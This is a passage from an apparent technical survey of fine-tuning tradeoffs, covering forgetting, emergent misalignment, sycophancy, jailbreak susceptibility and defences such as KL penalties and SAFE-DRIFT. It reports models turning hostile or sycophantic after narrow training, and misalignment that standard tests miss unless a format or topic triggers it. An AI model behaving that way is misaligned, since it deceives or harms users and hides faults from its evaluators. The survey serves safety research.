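| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 6.9, 52.4 | 26.2, 61.1 | 1.6, 2.6 |
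| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 34.6, 39.3 | 28.9, 48.4 | 0.3, 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 25.3, 796.7 | 24.2, 1254.7 | −0.6, 70.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 3.0, 25.0 | 6.2, 47.8 | 0.6, 1.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 14.0, 3.0 | 11.9, 9.2 | 0.5, 0.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 19.5, 896.1 | 29.5, 846.6 | 0.9, 34.9 |

GRPO has both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in every row. But between Self-SFT and SFT, the model with the larger divergence forgot less in four of the six rows. The amount of forgetting at a given divergence also varies by task. GRPO on Countdown reached a divergence of 70.6 with no forgetting, while SFT on IFEval lost 26.2 points at a divergence of 61.1. A divergence threshold chosen on one task would therefore be misleading on another. Each divergence is estimated from 100 examples, so noise may explain some of the smaller reversals between Self-SFT and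 SFT.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another. Each correlation is based on six models. With six points, two unrelated quantities will show a correlation stronger than 0.8, positive or negative, about one time in twenty.

Even a high correlation across runs would not show that divergence causes forgetting. A higher learning rate increases both divergence on the new task and forgetting, so the two will rise together in any sweep over learning rates, whether or not one causes the other. A wide sweep also makes a predictor look stronger than it is for practical choices. In the digit task, the highest learning rate was more than 300 times the lowest, so the networks ranged from barely changed to drastically changed, and telling those apart is much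 easier than ranking two sensible recipes.

Experiments that change the divergence deliberately are better evidence. The oracle-label experiment did this, and forgetting fell as predicted. But labels to which the model already assigns high probability also produce smaller losses and updates, so divergence was not the only thing that changed. The KL penalty that Riemer and colleagues applied on the target prompts is closer to a direct test, and its weakest setting cut forgetting by almost half without reducing the task gain.

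*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on how much performance on an earlier task can fall, based on the KL divergence on that task's prompts. The forgetting law instead uses the new task's prompts, and no proof connects the two. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) builds a theory of forgetting on the law, which it lists as an assumption. Shenfeld and colleagues themselves write that they have no explanation for why a large shift on the new task disrupts older knowledge.

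Replay is probably an exception to the law, because it limits how much the model's outputs change on other prompts but not on the new task. Two models could then have the same divergence on the new task but forget very different amounts, so a team that uses replay still has to test the old abilities directly.

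## Curves for misalignment, sycophancy and other unwanted behaviour

GPT-4o began giving hostile answers after training on insecure code. This side effect was a new behaviour rather than a lost skill. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects.

Misalignment, sycophancy and other unwanted behaviour need a different off-target axis, because the original model hardly ever shows them, so there is no earlier score to fall from, and because open-ended questions have no answer key. Papers usually plot the share of misaligned answers. This share depends on which questions the researchers ask, which model judges the answers, and how bad an answer must be to count as misaligned.

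### Judges and thresholds

Most papers follow the procedure of Betley and colleagues. The tuned model answers a few open-ended questions many times each, and another language model, the judge, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that without the coherence condition, the measured misalignment rate would rise whenever the model became less fluent.

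Counting only coherent answers as misaligned can also hide a problem. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to prevent emergent misalignment during training. One setting lowered the misalignment rate from 4.01% to 0.72%, but the share of incoherent answers, which can't count as misaligned, rose from 19% to 55%. A misalignment rate is therefore hard to interpret without the incoherence rate.

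A single rate also combines different kinds of misbehaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that scores eight kinds separately, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dangerous content. It has 3,202 test items, while earlier tests used about fifty questions or fewer. The researchers compare each model with its own starting point and leave out items on the subject of its training data, since a model trained on bad medical advice is expected to give bad medical advice. For twelve of the thirteen training datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers.

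In a study of eight models, fine-tuned models with nearly the same rate on the original questions could have very different profiles. Two recipes at the same point on a misalignment axis may therefore pose different risks.

EMERGE also treats refusals differently for different behaviours. If a model refuses a request for dangerous content, the refusal counts as a good answer. On a test of sycophancy, a refusal gives the judge nothing to assess, so EMERGE leaves it out of the calculation. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 sycophancy questions and gives sycophantic answers to 10 of the rest. Its rate is 20%, not 10%, so a recipe can't improve its score just by making the model refuse more.

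### Keeping bad medical advice narrow

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, drew tradeoff curves for methods that try to let a model learn from its training data without becoming misaligned elsewhere. They allowed each method a small set of alignment data, less than a quarter the size of the training data, which did not cover every situation where the model might misbehave. Developers face the same limit, because they can't write examples for every situation in advance. The seven methods were:

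- Mixing adds the alignment examples to the training data, with or without extra weight.
- A KL penalty keeps the model's outputs on the alignment examples close to the original model's.
- A representation constraint does the same for the model's internal activity on those examples.
- Gradient projection removes the part of each task update that lies along the gradient of the alignment data.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one.
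- Safe LoRA projects the LoRA update onto directions taken from the difference between the aligned model and its base model.
- O-LoRA learns the task and the alignment data in separate low-rank subspaces at right angles to each other.

The first experiment trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, with about 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers as alignment data. One axis showed the target score, which was the share of misaligned answers to medical questions. A higher score was better because the bad advice stood in for behaviour that might be useful in one setting and harmful in others. The other axis showed the share of aligned answers to general questions.

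The judge, GPT-4.1 nano, never scored the original model's answers below 80, so the researchers counted any answer below 80 as misaligned. An answer with a score of 60 counts as misaligned in this experiment but not under the usual threshold of 30. The stricter cut-off detects smaller changes, but the resulting rates can't be compared with those in most other papers.

Plain mixing made general alignment slightly worse. Giving the alignment examples more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical behaviour. The KL penalty and DPO had the best frontiers, and longer training with the KL penalty improved the tradeoff further. Safe LoRA did worse than most, though a team can apply it after training. O-LoRA did so poorly that the researchers left it off the plots.

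One reader was surprised by the gap between mixing and the KL penalty, since the penalty is much like training on the original model's own answers to the same prompts. Part of the gap may arise because, if the alignment answers come from another source, mixing teaches the model to imitate that source, while the penalty keeps it close to its own earlier behaviour. The choice of examples also mattered, as mixing worked better with a more varied safety dataset.

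### Sycophancy from correct mathematics

The second experiment used training data with no bad answers. Azarbal and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed a correct answer and asked the model to confirm it. The data therefore contained many confirmations but no corrections.

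Training improved the model's mathematics, including remainder calculations, which were never explicitly mentioned in the data. It also made the model more likely to confirm wrong answers, especially in mathematics but also on capital cities and medicine. The researchers counted a confirmation as sycophantic only if the model gave the right answer when asked directly. This separates sycophancy from ignorance, but the set of questions on which the model can be counted as sycophantic grows as it learns more mathematics.

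The alignment data consisted of corrections to false claims about capital cities. The KL penalty and the representation constraint both looked promising, and gradient projection had the best position on the plot, but it has no obvious strength setting to vary, so it appears as a single point rather than a curve. The error bars were also wide, even with six runs per method, so this ranking is weaker evidence than the medical one.

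### Two kinds of gain on one axis

Azarbal and colleagues define performance on the training task separately from capability generalization, which is improvement on related tasks, but they plot both on a single axis to make the figures easier to read. In the mathematics experiment, the single axis can hide whether a method stops only the unwanted generalization or all generalization.

Suppose two invented methods both eliminate sycophancy, and the merged score is a plain average.

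| Method | Common divisors | Remainders | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 40 | 65 |
| Y | 70 | 60 | 65 |

The two methods share one point on the plot. But if the original model scored 40 on remainders, the model trained with X has learned nothing beyond the training task, while Y has kept the useful generalization and removed the harmful kind, as the experiment intended. Merging can also make one method falsely appear to dominate another. If X scored 94 on common divisors, it would dominate Y on the plot despite still scoring 20 points lower on remainders.

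In the medical experiment, the target axis has only one score, so less detail is lost. But that score comes from eight rephrased training questions, so a model that has learned to give bad medical advice in general could score the same as one that has only memorised bad answers to those questions.

### What the defences cost on harmless tasks

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models may not know which datasets will cause trouble, so it might apply the same defence to every run. Kaczér and colleagues therefore tested defences on harmless tasks as well as on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for most of the tests and compared these approaches:

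- A KL penalty compares the tuned and original models on the fine-tuning data itself.
- LDIFS penalises changes in the model's internal activity, but it hardly reduced misalignment.
- Persona-vector steering adds a direction associated with evil behaviour to the model's internal activity during training. This removes some of the pressure on the weights to move that way, and the direction is absent when people use the model.
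- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant, and leaves that instruction out afterwards.
- Interleaving mixes in ordinary chat examples.

Their improved version, Interleaving++, chooses chat examples that misaligned models find improbable. If L_mis is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models on an answer and L_aligned is the aligned model's loss, each example gets the score

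s = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

where the small constant ε prevents very low losses from dominating the ranking. The method takes the examples with the highest scores and drops refusals, because training on many refusals made the model's answers to general questions less coherent.

The results for bad medical advice form a clear tradeoff curve. All figures are percentages, and λ is the strength of the KL penalty.

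| Method | Misaligned, medical questions | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 51.73 | 19.75 | 11.21 |
| KL, λ = 0.01 | 53.43 | 15.38 | 4.25 |
| KL, λ = 0.03 | 52.53 | 10.25 | 2.88 |
| KL, λ = 0.1 | 35.77 | 1.58 | 0.54 |
| KL, λ = 0.3 | 6.60 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Interleaving++, 5% extra data | 52.35 | 1.48 | 10.62 |

Interleaving++ dominates the KL penalty at λ = 0.1 on the first two columns, because it learns more of the medical behaviour and causes slightly less general misalignment. It no longer dominates when incoherence is added as a third axis. Larger models may also need more data. With the 32-billion-parameter model, 7.89% of general answers were misaligned with 5% extra data, compared with 0.42% with 50%.

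The drop in performance on harmless tasks varies widely. The first two columns below show accuracy on algebra problems in which plus and times have swapped meanings, and on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The third column comes from a separate experiment that used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics.

| Method | Swapped operators | Faroese | Mathematics |
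|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| No defence | 30.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL, strength 0.1 | 0.0 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| Persona vector, strength 5 | 34.9 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 34.6 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Interleaving, 5% | 28.5 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
| Interleaving++, 5% | 36.1 | 40.3 | not tested |

The KL penalty prevented the model from learning the swapped operators at all. The original model assigns high probability to answers that treat a plus sign as addition, and the penalty applies to the same examples that teach a different meaning. Azarbal and colleagues apply their penalty to separate alignment examples, so the model can still change on the task. The two papers reach opposite conclusions about KL penalties, but they tested different ways of applying them.

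The zero result also comes from a single penalty strength, which Kaczér and colleagues chose because it reduced misalignment by over 90%. On the insecure-code data, a penalty strength of λ = 0.03 kept nearly all of the target behaviour and still cut general misalignment from 4.01% to 0.54%. That strength might also have let the model learn the new operators.

Persona-vector steering worked well with supervised fine-tuning. Five repeated runs confirmed its gain on Faroese, but most of the supervised scores come from single runs, so differences of a few points mean little. With reinforcement learning, steering left the model much worse than before training.

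### When the alignment data resembles the test

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. It applies to alignment axes because the same kind of example can be used for both training and testing. If a team mixes polite answers to everyday questions into the training data and then tests the model on everyday questions, the measured misalignment rate will fall even if the model still misbehaves elsewhere.

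Azarbal and colleagues found that models fitted their limited alignment data without becoming more aligned in general. In the sycophancy experiment, only corrections about common divisors, and not those on more distant subjects, prevented sycophancy about common divisors.

They reproduced the problem in a toy task. A Gemma model learned to assign colours to points according to a trigger word from one of seven categories, such as animals, foods or emotions. They then reversed the colours for positive emotions only, and accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category mostly restored accuracy on that word alone. Adding five words from one category also began to restore accuracy in others, but words for negative emotions, which are close in meaning to the retrained category, rarely did.

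Random strings were the exception, since a single one restored much of the accuracy on the others. The researchers attribute this to random strings being far in meaning from positive emotions. But random strings had a different colour rule from the start, which may also have made them easier to separate.

The clearest evidence that a standard test can mislead comes from Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked it the standard questions. Fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one trained on 90%. A curve drawn only from the standard questions would wrongly suggest that mixing in harmless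 chat almost eliminates misalignment.

A topic can also trigger misaligned answers. After training on a set of recipes in which 20% were for poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

Further training on harmless data worked better than mixing but did not fully remove the misalignment. A model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chat examples gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python instruction, about ten times the rate without the instruction.

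These results weaken the case for Interleaving++, which also mixes harmless chat into bad data. Kaczér and colleagues report that it reduced emergent misalignment by 94% on average, but they measured this with the eight standard questions in three formats. If a model trained on bad medical advice misbehaves only when an everyday question mentions a hospital, this test would miss it. A team can check for this by plotting a second misalignment rate, measured on questions that share the subject or format of the training data.

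Superficial features of the alignment data can also distort results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, which then stayed aligned even when it was trained on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. Answer length may therefore partly determine where a method that uses alignment data falls on a tradeoff curve.

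### Six training objectives at different scales

Harmless data can also make a model less safe. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) trained models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity with six objectives: SFT, SFT with a KL penalty, DPO, inoculation prompting, conditional fine-tuning and ORPO. Conditional fine-tuning puts a marker for safe or unsafe behaviour before each prompt, and ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss. Training ranged from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens.

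The researchers used two off-target axes. One was the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. The other was how often the model chose answers typical of narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy.

After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the objectives differed in task accuracy but hardly at all in jailbreak success. The differences in jailbreak success grew with more training. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 73.5% accuracy with inoculation prompting, and 9.3% of jailbreaks succeeded. With ORPO, it reached 60.0% accuracy, and 8.7% of jailbreaks succeeded. Neither method was better on both measures, but ORPO's accuracy was 13.5 points lower while its jailbreak success rate was only 0.6 points lower.

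The methods rank differently on personality drift. Models trained with inoculation prompting drifted about as much as SFT models at large budgets, while those trained with ORPO or the KL penalty showed no significant drift. A team that measured only jailbreaks would choose inoculation prompting and miss the personality drift.

The evidence on jailbreaks is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe SFT and DPO as the most vulnerable objectives, and a plot of one jailbreak supports this. But averaged over all five jailbreaks and all training budgets on the mathematics dataset, SFT had the second-lowest jailbreak success rate (8.5%) and the KL penalty had the highest (11.5%). On the other three datasets, the averages differ by less than two percentage points.

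Some objectives also had more information than others. DPO and ORPO trained on pairs that included unsafe answers as examples to avoid, while SFT used no safety data. All six objectives used the same learning rate, so ORPO, whose accuracy was low at small and medium budgets, may look safer partly because it learned less.

### Changes in both directions

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (July 2026), Elcock, Shen and colleagues measured 15 aspects of alignment, from refusing harmful requests to accepting shutdown. They trained four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, using SFT or reinforcement learning.

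The four models and 15 aspects give 60 measurements per method. With SFT, 28 of them improved, 30 got worse and two did not change. Changes ranged from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 18. Gains and losses would mostly cancel out in a signed average, so the researchers averaged the absolute sizes of the changes. This average was 4.96 points for SFT and 1.53 for reinforcement learning. Like KL divergence, it counts improvements as well as damage.

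That can make a KL penalty on SFT look better than it is. In tests on two of the models, raising the penalty's strength from 0 to 0.5 reduced the average change from 4.68 to 2.29 points. But the penalty shrank good changes as well as bad ones, so some of that reduction is lost improvement.

The gap between SFT and reinforcement learning may also depend on the settings. Each method used one learning rate per dataset, and the SFT rates were two to four times those for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also included a small KL penalty. Gentler SFT settings might narrow the gap, as they did in the reruns by Joshi and colleagues.

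### Side effects that depend on earlier training

A curve for one starting model may not apply to another, even if the two behave identically before fine-tuning. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) demonstrated this with documents about invented characters. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. Models trained on documents about Ducky showed neither behaviour afterwards. But when they were then fine-tuned on examples of the rubber-duck style alone, they began urging users to let their friendships fade.

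The experiment covered three characters and two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B. The second behaviour appeared in 0% of answers after either the documents or the fine-tuning alone, and in 23% to 93% after both.

The effect was selective. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on a similar behaviour, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, the second behaviour appeared in at most 10% of answers. Finding no side effect from one fine-tuning task is therefore weak evidence that another will have none.

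Such links can also form a chain. The researchers added documents about another character that discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers. No document described the rubber-duck style and recommending whisky together, so searching the training data for one would not reveal the link.

Unlearning the second behaviour before fine-tuning prevented it from appearing, but only because the researchers knew what to remove. Researchers can look for such links with less compute by prompting the model. When a system prompt told the document-trained Qwen model to adopt the first behaviour, the second appeared in 45% to 56% of answers, without any fine-tuning. A team could run this check before a sweep, though it would still have to guess which behaviours to test for.

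## When a task gain can be separated from its side effects

Fine-tuning on a rubber-duck style made models discourage friendships because of documents from their earlier training. In other cases, such as the SFT reruns at lower learning rates, a better training recipe removed most of the damage. Very small changes to the weights are a useful starting point for telling these cases apart, because simple formulas then give both the gain and the side effects.

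### The best small step

Let Δ be the change in the weights and g the gradient of the target loss, which lists how fast the loss rises with each weight. For a small Δ,

target gain ≈ −g · Δ

so half the step gives half the gain. Off-target drift, the average KL divergence from the original model on a set of reference prompts, behaves differently. It is zero when Δ is zero and can never be negative, so it starts out flat, like the bottom of a bowl. Its leading term is quadratic:

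drift ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

Halving the step therefore cuts the drift to a quarter. F is the Fisher information matrix of the reference prompts. To estimate it, researchers have the original model answer the prompts, calculate how fast the log-probability of each answer changes with each weight, and average the products of these slopes. The prompts don't need to come with correct answers, because the method uses the model's own. A large diagonal entry in F means that the corresponding weight strongly affects the outputs.

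Jung and colleagues look for the step with the largest target gain that keeps within two limits:

½ ΔᵀFΔ ≤ ρ and ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ρ is the drift budget, and ε keeps the step short enough for the approximations to hold. When both limits hold the step back, the best step satisfies g + σFΔ + 2μΔ = 0, where the positive numbers σ and μ measure how strongly each limit acts. Solving for Δ gives

Δ = −c (F + aI)⁻¹ g

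where I is the identity matrix, a = 2μ/σ, and c brings the step to length ε. With a large a, the step follows the plain gradient. With a small a, it shrinks along the directions in which F is large.

Suppose a model has two weights, with F = diag(4, 0.1) and g = (−1, −1). Changing either weight by the same small amount helps the target task equally, but changing the first affects the reference prompts 40 times as strongly. The first two steps in the table have length 1.

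| Step | Δ | Gain | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1.03 |
| Corrected, a = 0.1 | (0.05, 1.00) | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Plain gradient, shortened | (0.52, 0.52) | 1.05 | 0.56 |

The corrected step keeps about 74% of the plain step's gain with about 5% of its drift. Shortening the plain step until it gives the same gain leaves 55% of the drift, so most of the improvement comes from changing the step's direction.

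If g = (−1, 0), the correction does nothing. Only the first weight helps the task, so the best direction is (1, 0) for any a, with a gain of 1 and a drift of 2. Changing the second weight too would add drift but no gain. Only a smaller step reduces the drift, and half the step has a gain of 0.5 and a drift of 0.5.

These formulas also give the lowest possible drift for a gain of G, if we ignore the limit on length:

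G² / (2 gᵀF⁻¹g)

For a gain of 0.5, the minimum drift is 0.012 nats when g = (−1, −1) and 0.5 nats when g = (−1, 0). As long as the approximations hold, no training method can achieve the same gain with less drift, because the minimum depends only on the model, the target task and the reference prompts. Plotting the minimum drift against the gain gives a tradeoff curve, on which doubling the gain quadruples the drift.

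### What a drift budget guarantees

The √(D/2) bound limits the average rise in unwanted outputs across the reference prompts. At a drift of 0.02 nats, the limit is 10 percentage points, but the rise on individual prompts can be larger. If all the drift falls on a tenth of the prompts, the average drift on those prompts is 0.2 nats, and the limit for that group is about 32 points.

The guarantee applies only to the calculated step, with a small allowance for the error in the quadratic formula, and not to the trained model. SAFE-DRIFT, the method of Jung and colleagues, selects real training examples whose combined gradient approximates the calculated step, then fine-tunes on them in the usual way. The combined gradient never matches that step exactly, and training takes many steps instead of one. The researchers therefore recommend choosing ρ by measuring drift on separate validation prompts.

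### Four tests on real data

Jung and colleagues tested SAFE-DRIFT on OLMo-2 models with 7 billion parameters. They compared it with random selection and three other ways of choosing data: DSIR, which matches the wording of the target examples; LESS, which matches their gradients; and Prismatic, which favours variety. The table shows changes from the original model, in points, averaged over three runs. For stereotypes, a change closer to zero is better.

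| Target task | Protected behaviour | Entanglement | Target, SAFE-DRIFT | Target, others | Protected, SAFE-DRIFT | Protected, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Stereotypes | 0.31 | +13.2 | +11.6 to +13.6 | +0.1 | +0.5 to +1.2 |
| Medical questions | TruthfulQA | 0.77 | +1.5 | +2.1 to +3.9 | −3.8 | −8.3 to −6.2 |
| Emotional support | Mathematics | 0.08 | +3.9 | +3.7 to +5.3 | +8.4 | +6.4 to +7.2 |
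| Following instructions | MMLU | 0.26 | +4.1 | −0.4 to +3.5 | +0.5 | −0.8 to +0.5 |

Entanglement is the overlap between the directions that improve the target task and those that affect the reference prompts. To measure it, the researchers split each candidate example's gradient into a part along the directions that most affect the reference prompts and a part outside them. The score is the share of candidates for which both parts help the target task.

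The medical setting had the highest entanglement, and SAFE-DRIFT reduced the damage to TruthfulQA there but improved medical performance less than any other method. The emotional-support setting had the lowest entanglement, and every method improved both the target task and mathematics. Loosening the drift budget there tended to raise both scores, so there was no tradeoff between them.

This pattern fits the theory, but the entanglement score is crude because it counts only the signs of the two parts, not their sizes. In the two-weight example, candidates with gradients (−1, −0.01) and (−0.01, −1) would both count as entangled, although the first acts almost entirely on the sensitive weight. Four settings are also too few to show that the score predicts a tradeoff.

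The lower medical accuracy did not persist in the paper's other experiments. In a rerun with the same kinds of reference data, SAFE-DRIFT gained 9.0 points on medical questions, more than any other method (2.2 to 7.8). It lost 10.5 points on TruthfulQA, less than three of the four other methods (10.7 to 12.5) but more than LESS (10.0). It did much better on BBQ, a test of social bias.

In another comparison, Prismatic with a KL penalty on the reference text gained 3.0 points on medical questions and improved the protected scores by 0.9. SAFE-DRIFT gained 3.4 points on medical questions, but the protected scores fell by 3.5. The difference between the two gains is smaller than the variation between runs, which was one to three points. Despite high entanglement, the model trained with the penalty improved about as much on medical questions with less harm to the protected scores, so at least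 part of the medical tradeoff came from the method.

The comparison with replay is harder to interpret. On programming, SAFE-DRIFT gained 13.2 points. The other selectors gained about 12 points without replay, but only 1.3 to 5.2 when the researchers mixed in replayed reference examples. Drift was also higher with replay than in the paper's separate runs without it, although replay is meant to reduce drift. The replayed sentences came from a test of stereotypes and may have been unlike anything the model would write, so this is weak evidence against replay in general.

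### Where the small-step approximation fails

In the medical comparison with KL penalties, the model trained on SAFE-DRIFT's selection drifted by about 4 nats. The bound on unwanted outputs already allows a rise of 100 percentage points at 2 nats, so it is uninformative at 4. The Fisher formula can still help rank runs by drift at that distance. Across a sweep of drift budgets, the rank correlation between predicted and measured drift was 0.97 in the medical setting and 0.67 in the emotional-support setting.

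Predicted drift was less reliable for comparing selection methods. In a programming test with OLMo-2-7B, SAFE-DRIFT's predicted drift was about one-twelfth that of the next-best method. Its measured drift was 0.0127 nats, near the top of the other methods' range of 0.0098 to 0.0129. Across five models, SAFE-DRIFT always had the lowest predicted drift, but it had the lowest or tied-for-lowest measured drift in only two.

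One reason for such gaps is that the gradient changes during training. Suppose that, in the two-weight example, the target loss is −θ₂ − θ₁θ₂ and both weights start at zero. The initial gradient is (0, −1), so training at first moves only θ₂. As θ₂ grows, the slope for θ₁, the sensitive weight, becomes nonzero (−0.1 when θ₂ reaches 0.1), and training moves θ₁ too. After a short time t, θ₂ has moved by about t and θ₁ by about t²/2. The drift from θ₁ is then about ½ × 4 × (t²/2)², or t⁴/2, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

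*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for the loss of safety behaviour. The proof assumes that a few directions account for nearly all the sensitivity, that the first step almost avoids them, and that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends later steps towards them. Early in training, damage then grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. Removing the sensitive part of the gradient only at the start would therefore not be enough.

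The paper calls this damage inevitable, but that holds only if its conditions do. The researchers didn't measure the bending in a language model because the calculation takes too much compute, so they tested a simpler overlap score, which puts the final weight change into the Fisher formula. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the datasets that made models more harmful from the harmless ones. With LoRA, which Jung and colleagues used in their main experiments, it didn't clearly track harm. The score also requires a model that has already been fine-tuned, so a team can't use it in this form to predict harm before training.

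The Fisher matrix also changes during training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning concentrates the sensitivity of safety behaviour in the model's later layers. A matrix calculated only once, beforehand, can therefore miss directions that become sensitive during training.

### Spillover from a few examples

Keeping the weights close to their original values may not prevent side effects. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, study a model that learns a few examples by gradient descent on squared error. They use the term spillover for the resulting change in its outputs on other inputs, and prove that

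spillover ≥ C (γr/s)²

where r is the size of the correction to the outputs on the training examples, s is the most those outputs can change per unit of movement in the weights, and C is a constant. The argument has two parts. To make the correction, the weights must move by at least about r/s. With so few examples, gradient descent moves them almost entirely along the gradients of the model's outputs on those examples. The overlap γ measures how much a unit step in any of these directions must change the outputs on the other inputs.

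The two-weight example shows when a task gain can be separated from its side effects. Suppose the output on a single training example is θ₁ + θ₂ and must rise by 1, and let diag(4, 0.1) measure the effect on other inputs. Gradient descent moves both weights by 0.5, which causes a drift of 0.51. The step (0.02, 0.98) also fits the example, but with a drift of only 0.05. Most of the drift therefore comes from the direction in which gradient descent moves the weights. But if the output is θ₁ alone, every method must move θ₁ by 1, which causes a drift of at least 2.

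In experiments with linear models and a small attention network, spillover rose with the overlap. Penalising weight changes made the weights move much less, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large. Spillover also grew when the researchers spread the other inputs further from the training examples. This is expected in a linear model, where larger inputs amplify any change in the weights, but it shows that distance alone does not prevent spillover.

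Awasthi and colleagues did not test the theory on large language models, which are usually trained with a different loss. The limit also weakens as the number of examples grows, because γ reflects the least sensitive direction among them. The limit is therefore more relevant to small edits than to fine-tuning on thousands of examples.

### Narrow solutions and general ones

A model may tend to learn a side effect along with a task even when it could learn the task alone. Anna and Ed investigated this for emergent misalignment in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They used a KL penalty to preserve behaviour in other domains and trained models that gave bad medical advice but did not give misaligned answers to general questions, which shows that a narrow solution exists.

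The general solution was easier for training to reach and keep. It had a lower training loss, even after adjusting for the size of the weight change, and random changes to the weights harmed its performance less. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, the model became generally misaligned. A team that separates a gain from its side effects this way may therefore lose the separation if someone later trains the model on the same data without the penalty.

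Changing the training schedule may not be enough to find the narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. They also used the model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would later get misaligned answers. This suggests the side effect depends heavily on the model and data. But the effect may not be equally stable for all data, since Rao and colleagues found that misalignment was sensitive to surface features such as answer length, and saw only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

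Concept ablation fine-tuning blocks the unwanted solution without a penalty or extra training data. Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, first use interpretability tools to find directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, they remove the part of the activity h that lies along each direction v:

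h′ = h − (h · v)v

where v has length 1. If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). Training then can't lower the loss by making more use of that concept, so it has to find another way to fit the data. The method cut misaligned responses tenfold without lowering performance on the training distribution.

Removing directions works only if researchers can identify the right ones. If the target task needs information along one of them, removing that direction could also reduce the task gain. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes finding the direction from the LoRA update, without labels, and changing the weight gradients instead of the activations. The model can then still use information it had already learned along that direction.

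### Fixed tradeoffs and poor methods

One model that keeps the gain and avoids the side effect is enough to show that a tradeoff was not fixed. Kaczér and colleagues' tests on bad legal advice show how this can work. The figures are percentages of misaligned answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, with one run per method. A high rate on legal questions means that the model learned the target behaviour.

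| Method | Legal questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22.73 | 25.29 |
| KL penalty | 8.73 | 2.21 |
| Persona-vector steering | 3.93 | 1.00 |
| Interleaving++ | 21.73 | 0.79 |

Interleaving++ keeps nearly all of the legal behaviour and has the lowest rate of general misalignment. The tradeoff in the first three rows, where avoiding general misalignment meant losing most of the legal behaviour, therefore came from the methods. This conclusion holds only for the questions in the test, since models trained on mixed data can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad examples.

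A poor method can also worsen both task performance and side effects. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that Safe LoRA made Llama models safer but less capable. On a Qwen model fine-tuned on science questions, however, it reduced both safety and accuracy compared with ordinary LoRA.

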